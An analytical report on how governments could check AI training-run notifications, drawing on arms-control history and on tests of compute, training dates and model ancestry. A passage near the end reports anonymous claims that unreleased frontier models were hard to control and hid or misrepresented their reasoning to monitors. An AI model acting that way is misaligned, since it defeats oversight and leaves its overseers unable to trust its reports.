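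The closest precedent for a missing AI notification is Zapad-81, a military exercise for which the Soviet Union did not give the notice required by the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement on European security. Western governments could watch an exercise of that size as it happened, so the exposure lag was close to zero. The US government listed the failure as a violation in 1984, but Russia was still avoiding notifications decades later. Ford describes Russian exercises of up to 100,000 troops that Moscow exempted from advance notice by calling them "snap" exercises.

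The Krasnoyarsk radar is the main success. Soviet diplomats first said that it tracked spacecraft, and later offered to stop building it if the United States stopped building two of its own radars. The US government insisted that Moscow dismantle the radar, and in 1989 Moscow agreed and admitted the violation. Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American persistence and some to Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and tighter control over the Soviet military. With only one case, it is impossible to tell how much each cause contributed.

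The United States had also weakened its own threat. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential prerequisite for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty. Moscow may also have lost little by giving up the radar. Reagan's officials feared it would help guide a nationwide missile defence, but Hafemeister, who worked on arms control for the US Senate, considers it militarily insignificant.

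Even a severe penalty weakened over time. UN sanctions cut Iraq's imports from $7.6 billion in 1990 to about $1 billion a year. By 2000 imports had reached $13.7 billion, because the UN had let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and Iraq had exploited the scheme with other governments' help. France and Russia, which wanted to do business with Iraq, abstained along with China and Malaysia when the Security Council voted in 1999 to set up a new inspection body.

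Russia lost little by testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty from 2008. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, but Russia denied it and later deployed several battalions of the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019, which freed it to build such missiles too but did not make Russia worse off than before the violation. Iklé thought this kind of response would not deter anyone.

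Accusations can also be wrong. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probably violating a treaty that limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Analysts estimated the size of each explosion from its seismic waves, which travel better through the rock under the Soviet test site than under the American one in Nevada. The official correction for this difference was much too small. Seismic magnitude rises by only about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in explosive size, so a correction that is 0.15 magnitude units too small makes a legal 150-kiloton test look like almost 240 kilotons.

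Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that six agencies split three to three over whether to make the accusation. Reagan broke the tie in favour. American measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 helped show that the correction was wrong, and President George H.W. Bush withdrew the accusation in 1990.

### Proving a truthful declaration

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. That autumn it declared its enriched uranium to the IAEA without saying what the material had been for. In March 1993 President F.W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme. South Africa had destroyed many of the weapons documents, but it gave inspectors years of operating records from its enrichment plant, which let them compare the uranium the plant should have produced with the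 declared stock. By September 1993 they had found no sign that anything was missing.

Iraq also destroyed most of its undeclared weapons stocks in 1991 with no inspectors present, and hid or destroyed many of the records. Some of these would have revealed other secrets, such as the missile propellant records, which would have shown that Iraq had produced its own oxidiser. From then on, Iraq could not prove that the weapons were gone. It submitted five supposedly complete declarations on biological weapons between 1992 and 1997 without settling the matter. After the United States and its allies invaded in 2003, they found that Iraq had destroyed virtually all of the weapons years earlier.

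South Africa and Iraq each hid a weapons programme and later gave up the weapons. South Africa wanted other governments to believe it had disarmed and had kept useful records, so inspectors could check its late disclosure within months. Saddam Hussein wanted sanctions lifted but also wanted his regional enemies to see him as dangerous, and inspectors were still asking about the missing weapons twelve years later. Late evidence can therefore clear an honest state only if the state has kept it and is willing to show it.

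### The cases nobody can study

Historians can study only the violations that were discovered, so they miss both the governments that were deterred by the threat of exposure and those that cheated and kept the secret. In a hypothetical world with 100 governments tempted to cheat, fear of exposure might deter 90, and outsiders might discover eight of the ten that cheat. In another such world, it might deter only 20, and outsiders might discover eight of the 80 that cheat. Historians in both worlds would have eight cases, and could not tell from them how well deterrence works.

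Koch and colleagues studied only violations, and they concede that critics might call their sample skewed. They answer that almost every arms control agreement of the past century has been violated. That is evidence that deterrence often fails at least once, but a treaty that one member breaks may still restrain the others.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) gives two reasons to think that few secret nuclear programmes remain undiscovered. A government that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has one. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Of the ten states known to have built nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them.

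When a government collapses, outsiders can search its files for secrets that nobody suspected, which partly avoids the selection problem. Such searches revealed German evasions that the Allies had never noticed, such as the tanks called tractors. In Iraq, the search after 2003 turned up far less than Western governments had expected. But governments that collapse or lose wars may not behave like those that survive, and nobody is likely to search American or Chinese files this way.

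Comparing different promises by the same government may be more useful. Ford, who was a senior US arms control official when he wrote, reports that up to 2020 Russia consistently complied with its agreements on long-range nuclear weapons while violating the INF Treaty. Inspectors checked long-range weapons for most of that time, whereas INF inspections had ended in 2001. This fits the idea that governments behave better when they expect exposure. However, by 2004 Russia openly wanted to end or change the INF Treaty, so it might have broken the treaty even under inspection. In 2023 it also suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty on long-range weapons.

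### Two readings of the record

On a pessimistic reading, exposure rarely changes much. None of the four governments Koch and colleagues study was deterred from cheating, and only the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended peacefully with the violation resolved. They conclude that deterring a determined violator may be nearly impossible, and that the threat of military action was the most effective pressure in the other three cases. The United States and China could hardly use such a threat over a false AI notification.

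Two other findings are more encouraging for a US-China agreement. Governments are more likely to break agreements that others force on them than those they join willingly. Agreements between two states are also easier to enforce than those among many, though this finding is based mainly on the Krasnoyarsk case.

Baker groups nuclear agreements into those against the spread of weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, but weaker systems have failed. The IAEA's basic inspections, for example, concentrated on declared sites and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

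The absence of known major failures is limited evidence that a verification system works, because undetected violations are never counted as failures. The strongest systems have also faced only a handful of known attempts at violation. A system that catches half of all violations would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. The Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access to look for secret sites, has had almost no serious tests of this kind.

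Better evidence comes from where governments chose to cheat. Baker finds that in about 50 years no state has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under full IAEA safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. This suggests that they feared exposure and so cheated where inspectors were not looking.

Iraq came close to being an exception. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it hoped to build a bomb quickly from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. It may have reasoned that, with war approaching, inspectors would find out too late for it to matter.

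Peh and Park argue that observers judge the IAEA by the wrong standard. It has no power to punish, so it succeeds if it produces evidence that other governments accept and can act on. By that standard it succeeded in North Korea, where its findings led to a Security Council resolution in 1993 and helped bring about the 1994 deal, which delayed the weapons programme.

Detection did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb. It left the NPT in 2003, the year Peh and Park's study ends, and tested a weapon in 2006. Penalties have also been slow to follow detection elsewhere. Opposition groups rather than inspectors revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002, and the first UN sanctions followed in December 2006.

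The two readings are compatible, since one concerns whether evidence emerges and the other whether anyone acts on it. But they are connected, because a government that has seen others go unpunished has less reason to tell the truth.

### What carries over to AI

AI development leaves no equivalent of the americium that builds up as plutonium decays. A state cannot change plutonium's decay rate, whereas a developer can delete a model or alter its logs. Sealed commitments could partly make up for this, but they protect only the records the state chose to include, and those may have been false from the start.

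Satellites can see large data centres, just as they could see the Krasnoyarsk radar. But the radar's location and the direction it faced revealed its purpose, which the outside of a data centre does not. The staff of AI companies are the direct counterparts of insiders, and the cloud providers and business partners that hold copies of a model abroad are those of foreign hosts.

Baker argues that states could accept inspections of AI chips on terms similar to those they accepted for nuclear plants, if engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing data and software. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Every strong nuclear verification system developed from a weaker one.

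Governments greatly strengthened the IAEA's powers only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb while the IAEA was inspecting it. The US-China incident channel could grow in a similar way, although it has no inspections to build on.

Baker's reasons for expecting nuclear secrets to come out apply less well to AI. A bomb cannot deter a rival that does not know about it, so its owner eventually has a reason to reveal it. A model that can break into foreign networks is most valuable while its targets know nothing about it, so its owner may never want to announce it.

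Peh and Park expect their argument to apply best where an impartial technical body can refer its findings to a body that can coerce states, as the IAEA can to the Security Council. AI has no such technical body, and the United States and China can each veto Security Council action. If either suspected the other of a false notification, it would have to interpret the evidence itself, as Washington did when it misjudged the Soviet nuclear tests.

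## What a released model or published paper reveals about its past

A government that doubts a notification about a training run can do little to check it until the developer releases the model. Its engineers can then query the model to try to determine how much computation was used to train it, when its training data ends, and whether it was built from another model.

How much outsiders can learn about a model's past depends on how it was released. Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model and examine its internal workings. Others keep the weights on their own servers and return only text, sometimes with the probability the model gave to each word. In a table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, most of the leading Chinese models of 2025 have downloadable weights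 and most of the leading American ones do not. The United States would therefore usually have more to examine in a Chinese model than China would in an American one.

### Training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate training compute. One, for when the hardware is known, multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, typically 30 to 50 per cent. For example, 30,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running for 96 days at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about 10^26 operations (FLOP).

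Another way is to count the operations. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (a number in the model's weights). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 42 trillion tokens therefore also needs about 10^26 FLOP. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. Downloadable weights show the exact number of parameters but not the number of training tokens, so outsiders still need that figure from the developer.

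When the developer discloses neither, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. For each benchmark, it uses models whose training compute is known to fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then reads off how much compute would normally produce the new model's scores. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate more reliable, as does comparing the model only with others that use compute about as efficiently.

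Epoch AI labels each estimate by its margin of error, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies within that margin. A "Confident" estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three, a "Likely" one by a factor of ten and a "Speculative" one by a factor of 31. An estimate generally gets the narrowest margin only if the developer has published the main details. A government that sent a false notification could ask the developer to publish figures that match it.

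Two models with nearly the same score can also have used very different amounts of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how to combine many benchmarks into one measure of capability without assuming any link to training compute. On Epoch AI's combined index, Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, scores 147.4. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from that December, scores 146.5. Epoch AI's central estimates of their training compute are 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, or about 120 times as much for Grok 4. The error ranges are wide enough to overlap at the extremes.

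### A run that looks three times too large

Suppose a state has notified a run of 10^26 FLOP, but the released model performs as if its developer had used three times as much compute. Epoch AI does not give a separate error range for estimates from benchmarks, so the table shows results for each of Epoch's three labels. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally likely.

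| Label | 90 per cent range | Chance that an honest run looks at least three times too large | Estimate at which only 1 per cent of honest runs look suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 5% | 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 22% | 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 30% | 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP |

With a "Likely" estimate, more than one in five honest states would look at least this suspicious. If the receiving state initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the real run was three times as large as notified, a "Likely" estimate would raise that to only 37 per cent, and even a "Confident" one would raise it to only 62 per cent.

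An honest state's model could also score high because it uses better algorithms. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling about every eight months, with a plausible range of two to 22 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer whose algorithms were 13 months ahead of those used in the comparison models would need a third as much compute.

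The developer may also have improved the model after the main run using little additional compute. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how DeepSeek rewarded an existing model for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. This training raised the score of the resulting model, R1-Zero, on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also produce high scores with little compute.

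Extra computation when the model answers questions also raises its score. R1-Zero's score rose further, to 86.7 per cent, when the researchers had it answer each problem many times and took its most common answer. All of this makes a model look as if its training run had been larger, without changing the training compute.

A developer can also release a weaker model than the best one it has, so a low score does not show that a run was small.

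The receiving state could learn more if the notification also gave the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the chip-hours. These figures have to agree with one another, and anyone with the weights can check the parameter count. If the notifying state reported 400 billion parameters in use for each token but the weights showed 800 billion, the reported 42 trillion tokens would imply 2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26. The notifying state could still understate the number of tokens, but it would have to adjust the chip-hours to match.

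### When training took place

A model cannot have learned about an event before it happened, so its training must have finished between the end date of its training data and its release. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates where the data ends by asking a model about dated events and finding the date after which its answers get worse. For Grok 4 that was late 2024, which matches xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. When the researchers asked Grok 4 for its cutoff, it gave November 2023. The test needs only text, so it works on models without downloadable weights, but it has no established overall error rate.

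Outsiders who can see a model's word probabilities can estimate when its training data ends, using a method that Cheng and colleagues published in 2024. The method tests the model on versions of the same text from different months and finds the month whose version the model predicts best. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses the method for 13 models. It also finds that how recent a model's answers are is a poor guide to when its data ends. Small models with data up to about 2023 often gave older answers to questions about facts that change regularly.

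*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the cutoff its developer states. The developer may give the cutoff only for the main training data and later add material from users that contains newer information. Some models also receive recent facts in the hidden instructions that accompany each question, so knowing those facts is not evidence of when a model was trained.

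Testing what a released model knows can show that training continued after the date a state reported. If a state reports that a run ended in March, but the model can answer questions about events in May without looking anything up, some training took place in May or later, although it may have been a small update after the main run. The test is less useful when the reported date is too late. If the state reports that the run ended in September and the data stops in January, the run could have finished in February. A state that wanted to hide a head start would report a later date than the true one, and this test would not expose it.

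### Ancestry

When a state has reported one training run and its developer releases two models, it matters whether one model descends from the other. The second may be adapted from the first, which takes little extra compute. If the two are unrelated, the second probably needed its own large run, which the state did not report.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether one model was adapted from another. Adapting a model usually changes it only a little, so the test gives the suspect model and its supposed parent the same varied prompts and counts how often they choose the same next word. It also counts how often unrelated control models agree with the supposed parent. If the suspect agrees significantly more often than any of the controls, it probably descends from that parent.

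In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) chose questions on which unrelated models are unlikely to agree by chance. They started with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and picked 40 that the parent model consistently got wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely did. In one example, an adapted version of the parent gave the same answer as the parent on 39 of the 40, and an unrelated model did so on ten. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 88 per cent of related pairs while wrongly linking 1 per cent of unrelated ones. The best older methods identified 19 per cent at the same false-positive rate. When they gave every model plain prompts instead of its usual format, the gap narrowed to 90 per cent for Stemma against 82 for the older methods.

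If these rates held for the two released models in the example, a 30 per cent estimated probability of an undeclared run would rise to about 78 per cent if the test found them unrelated, and fall below 1 per cent if it found them related. But the models in the study had at most 14 billion parameters, and nobody had altered them to evade the test. Zhang and colleagues advise against using Stemma as the only basis for enforcement.

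The test needs only text from the suspect but word probabilities from the parent. A government can therefore use the test only if it can examine both models, so it cannot trace a released model to a withheld one it has never seen.

Distillation is harder to detect, because the new model is trained on the original model's text and doesn't copy its weights. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained 50 small models on another model's reasoning and 50 on ordinary answers to the same questions. They measured how well each group predicted the first model's text, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. The test identified every distilled suspect and cleared every independent one at a false-positive level of 2 per cent, the lowest that 50 comparison models can support. It also identified models whose makers had reworded the text before training, though only at a 5 per cent level. However,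 the auditor must know some of the suspect's training questions and train the comparison models in the same way.

Looking for individual training examples is less reliable. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a method that, on one dataset, ranks a distilled training example above other text about 86 per cent of the time. Standard tests did so 44 to 47 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

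A developer can make detection easier by watermarking its model's text. A secret key slightly influences each word choice in a way readers cannot notice, and a model trained on enough of the text picks up a faint trace of the key. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect model's text with text produced under the real key and under many decoy keys. If the real key matches better than each of 999 decoys, the probability of that happening by chance is one in a thousand.

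At that false-positive rate, they detected 79 per cent of 1,200 distilled models when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45 per cent when it depended on three. The best earlier method that used only text detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. Further training on clean text can hide the trace from a test like this, but someone with the weights can still find it easily. The largest distilled models in the study had 8.2 billion parameters. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onwards, so the method cannot help with text from its earlier models.

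| Test | Access to the suspect model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about dated events (*LLMLagBench*) | Text | Matched the developer's date for Grok 4; no overall error rate |
| Dated versions of a text (*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*) | Word probabilities | A month for each of 13 models; no overall error rate |
| Shared wrong answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Text | 88% of related pairs found, 1% false positives |
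| Comparison models (Chen and Du) | Text or word probabilities | All distilled models found, 2% false positives |
| Watermarks (Chang and colleagues) | Text; weights give a stronger test | 45–79% of distilled models found, 0.1% false positives |

None of these tests strictly requires downloadable weights. But weights are necessary for an exact parameter count, and they are the surest way to get word probabilities when the developer doesn't offer them.

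### What DeepSeek published

Papers can reveal facts that outsiders cannot work out from the model. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with downloadable weights and a first version of the paper. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* eight months later, on 17 September. CTV News reported that this version was the first to include the training cost and the hardware used.

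DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds that the company had spent about $6 million on the base model R1 was built on. An updated version of the original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists 512 Nvidia H800 chips, which ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and 80 hours to train R1, or about 142,000 chip-hours in total. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $285,000, which is consistent with the cost DeepSeek disclosed.

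If each chip ran at 30 per cent of its top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, those hours amount to roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 4 per cent of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI lists for the May 2025 version of R1, a figure that includes training the base model. A notification about R1 that covered only this last stage could be accurate and still omit almost all the computation. Two states that agree to report training runs would have to decide whether a run includes the training of its base model.

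DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100 chips, which it had used to prepare experiments with a smaller model. The United States had banned Nvidia from exporting A100s and the more powerful H100s to China in October 2022. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s as well, while Nvidia said that it had used lawfully acquired H800s. The paper could not settle whether DeepSeek had H100s, because it lists only the chips used for one model.

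Peer review added some pressure on DeepSeek to explain. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the base model had probably been trained on some AI-generated text from the web. DeepSeek did not publish the training data. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be completely sure the denial was true, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method showed that R1 could have performed as well without copying.

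Researchers sometimes publish facts that their governments might have preferred to keep quiet. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which showed that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that Reuters later reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs across China. The evidence was already public, but somebody had to find and compare the documents, so the exposure lag for a receiving state lasts until its own analysts do this. A secret project that bars its staff from publishing would leave no such papers.

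### The distillation dispute

The United States and China have already argued over how Chinese models were made. In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. After DeepSeek released R1, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, American companies published accusations of industrial-scale distillation.

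In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies had used intermediaries to get around access restrictions, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

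The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged Washington not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the companies did not immediately respond to questions.

The advisory contains a mistake that China could use against it. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until 29 September 2025. All the Claude models on the list came out after the original R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions. This does not disprove the accusation, but a receiving state that wants others to believe its evidence should check such dates first.

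It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. An Anthropic official told Fox News that the improvement was substantial but that the company could not measure it precisely. Without knowing how much distillation improved a model, nobody can subtract that improvement from its scores to estimate how much compute the training run used.

More than a year and a half passed between the first reported signs and the agencies' advisory, and Beijing denied the charge. Seventeen days after the advisory, the two governments announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The accusation evidently did not prevent that agreement, although it may have hurt China in ways that are harder to see.

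### Records made during training

A developer can make later checks much more precise by keeping records during a training run. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, and that developers keep enough information about each run to show inspectors how it had produced those weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked out ways to check such records.

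A sealed commitment stops the developer from rewriting the records afterwards. The developer puts the record through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the file changes the whole string, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice make a different file that gives the same string. The notifying state hands over the string and keeps the file. The developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could guess a simple record, such as a single figure for training compute, by trying likely values until the string matched.

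From notification to opening the record, the procedure could work like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to a random number that it cannot choose freely. This number determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training data.
2. The notifying state reports the run and hands over a sealed commitment to the code, the list of data and the planned training compute.
3. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights at regular intervals and logs which data it used between them. The state sends a sealed commitment for each snapshot and its log.
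4. When the run ends, the state reports the total training compute and commits to the final weights.
5. On an agreed date, or after the model's release, the state opens the records to inspectors in a data centre that both governments trust. The inspectors check that every file matches its commitment.
6. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one snapshot to the next, and compare the results.
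7. They check that the released model is the final snapshot or descends from it.

If the state reported 10^26 FLOP for a run that really used 3 × 10^26, the developer would need a chain of snapshots leading from the starting weights to the released model with a third of the actual computation. It would have to forge some of them, and repeating the training over a forged interval would not reproduce the next snapshot. The random number in the first step prevents the developer from starting the recorded run with a model it had already trained in secret.

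The inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. If the developer divided it into 1,000 intervals and forged 100, repeating 20 random intervals would have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one forgery, and repeating 44 would raise that to 99 per cent. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, repeating 20 intervals would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek-V3.2. Storage should be manageable. A snapshot of a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes two terabytes, so 1,000 snapshots would fit on about 100 large hard drives, though repeating the intervals exactly also requires other data that could multiply the storage needed several times.

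Choi and colleagues also found a way to check a training log without repeating the training. A model temporarily fits the data it has just seen unusually well, so each snapshot should do best on the data that the log places immediately before it. If it does not, the log is probably false. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses a related effect to test whether one model descends from another. Later training examples leave a stronger trace than earlier ones, and descendants inherit this trace. An auditor who has kept the order of the examples can test whether a suspect model's behaviour reflects it. The log of a declared run could therefore help to identify descendants of the resulting model years later.

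These methods have practical limits. The same training steps can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors would have to accept small discrepancies, which a cheater might exploit. The records would also show inspectors how the developer trains its models, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest repeating the work in a mutually trusted data centre, though they call building one "a tall order".

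Sealed commitments make evidence clearer, which matters for deterrence, but they do not make it arrive sooner. In the earlier example, doubtful evidence roughly halved the longest delay that still deterred a false report. Good records could restore most of the lost time, provided the notifying state had agreed in advance to open them. The state could still refuse when the time came, but refusing would give the receiving state a reason for suspicion.

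### Runs that nobody declared

A state that seals the records of a run admits that the run exists. The receiving state could check every declared run perfectly and still miss one that its rival never declared.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to narrow this gap. Each data centre would keep a register of everything its chips did. Inspectors would check parts of the register, for example by repeating some of the listed work, and then add up the unexplained chip-hours. If there were too few for a large training run, the state could not have carried one out on those chips.

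The register has to be nearly complete for this to work. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 8 per cent of that. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for more than 92 per cent of the centre's chip-hours, and for even more if better algorithms had lowered the compute needed for a dangerous model.

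A developer can also split one run across many smaller sites, each with enough unexplained chip-hours to do part of the work. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. They wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. Until chips are tracked this way, a run on unregistered chips will be discovered only if the developer releases the model, the model leaves traces elsewhere, or someone who worked on it talks.

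## How long frontier models stay unseen

How soon a rival government can test a new model depends on how long the developer waits to release it. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the main stage of training, on a very large body of text) in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, believe that companies have since shortened this delay, though its exact length is often unknown.

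### From training to release

For most later models, the earliest publicly known date is the day an outside tester received a version. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the pseudonymous writer miclchen, lists these dates from developers' and testers' reports. An AI model did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Testers need a working version, so each model existed for at least the time between their first access and its release.

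All dates in the table are documented except those marked as inferred.

| Model | End of training | First known internal use or outside test | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Recruitment of testers from August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January–April 2024 (inferred) | Unknown | June 2024 | 2–5 months (inferred) |
| GPT-4o | Unknown | Early March 2024, unfinished versions | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks, partly during training |
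| GPT-5 | Unknown | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unknown | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | At least 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Unknown | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Unknown | 2 April 2026 | April 2026 | At least 7 days |
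| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, selected partners only | 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | 24 February 2026, as Mythos Preview (inferred) | June or early July 2026 (inferred) | About 4 months (inferred) |

The training date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in January 2025 that the company had trained it nine to twelve months earlier. If he meant the updated version of October 2024, the delay was six to nine months. The last row treats Fable 5 as the same model as Mythos Preview because The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, from late July, puts Fable 5's general release a few weeks earlier.

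The table cannot show whether delays have shortened since GPT-4. It gives the full delay for GPT-4, seven months, but only minimum delays for the other models. GPT-5, for example, could have existed for months before testers received it on 10 July. Epoch AI says only that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, none of these models was significantly more capable than the best models that companies had publicly documented by 19 May. Whatever these four companies had in mid-March, outsiders could therefore read about something comparable within about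 nine weeks.

Mythos Preview was publicly documented, but only selected partners could use it, so most outsiders could read about the model but not test it. METR let each company withdraw without public notice, so a company with something to hide could have left.

Even a six-week delay can matter, because time horizons grow by about 30 per cent over that period at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

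### Other lags

The delay before a model's release is separate from the lag of open-weight models (those with downloadable weights) behind closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined index. That figure compares the releases of different models, usually from different companies, and does not measure how long either company had its model before release.

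Suppose an American company finishes a closed model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company releases an equally capable open-weight model in July. The open-weight lag is four months. But the Chinese company was about six months behind in training if it finished its model just before the release, and only one month behind if it finished in February and held the model back. An American official who took four months as the lead would be wrong in both cases.

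GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by four American companies and found that 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. A foreign government can usually study these models anyway, because they are already on sale elsewhere.

### Models that may never come out

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer can keep a model internal for a few weeks or for the model's whole life. Outsiders cannot always predict which will happen. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues reported that Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. By July, the public could use Fable 5.

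Some employees think that the next models should be kept inside the companies. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, describes the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with them. These sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to the people monitoring them.

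Some of the people Mills spoke to thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

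These accounts are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist than satisfied ones. The companies have confirmed in announcements that they have stronger unreleased models, but not that those models are too dangerous to release. METR had found no large hidden lead in its exercise eight months earlier. The gap may have widened since then. METR's method also makes any lead look smaller, because it compared the internal models with public ones documented up to three months later.

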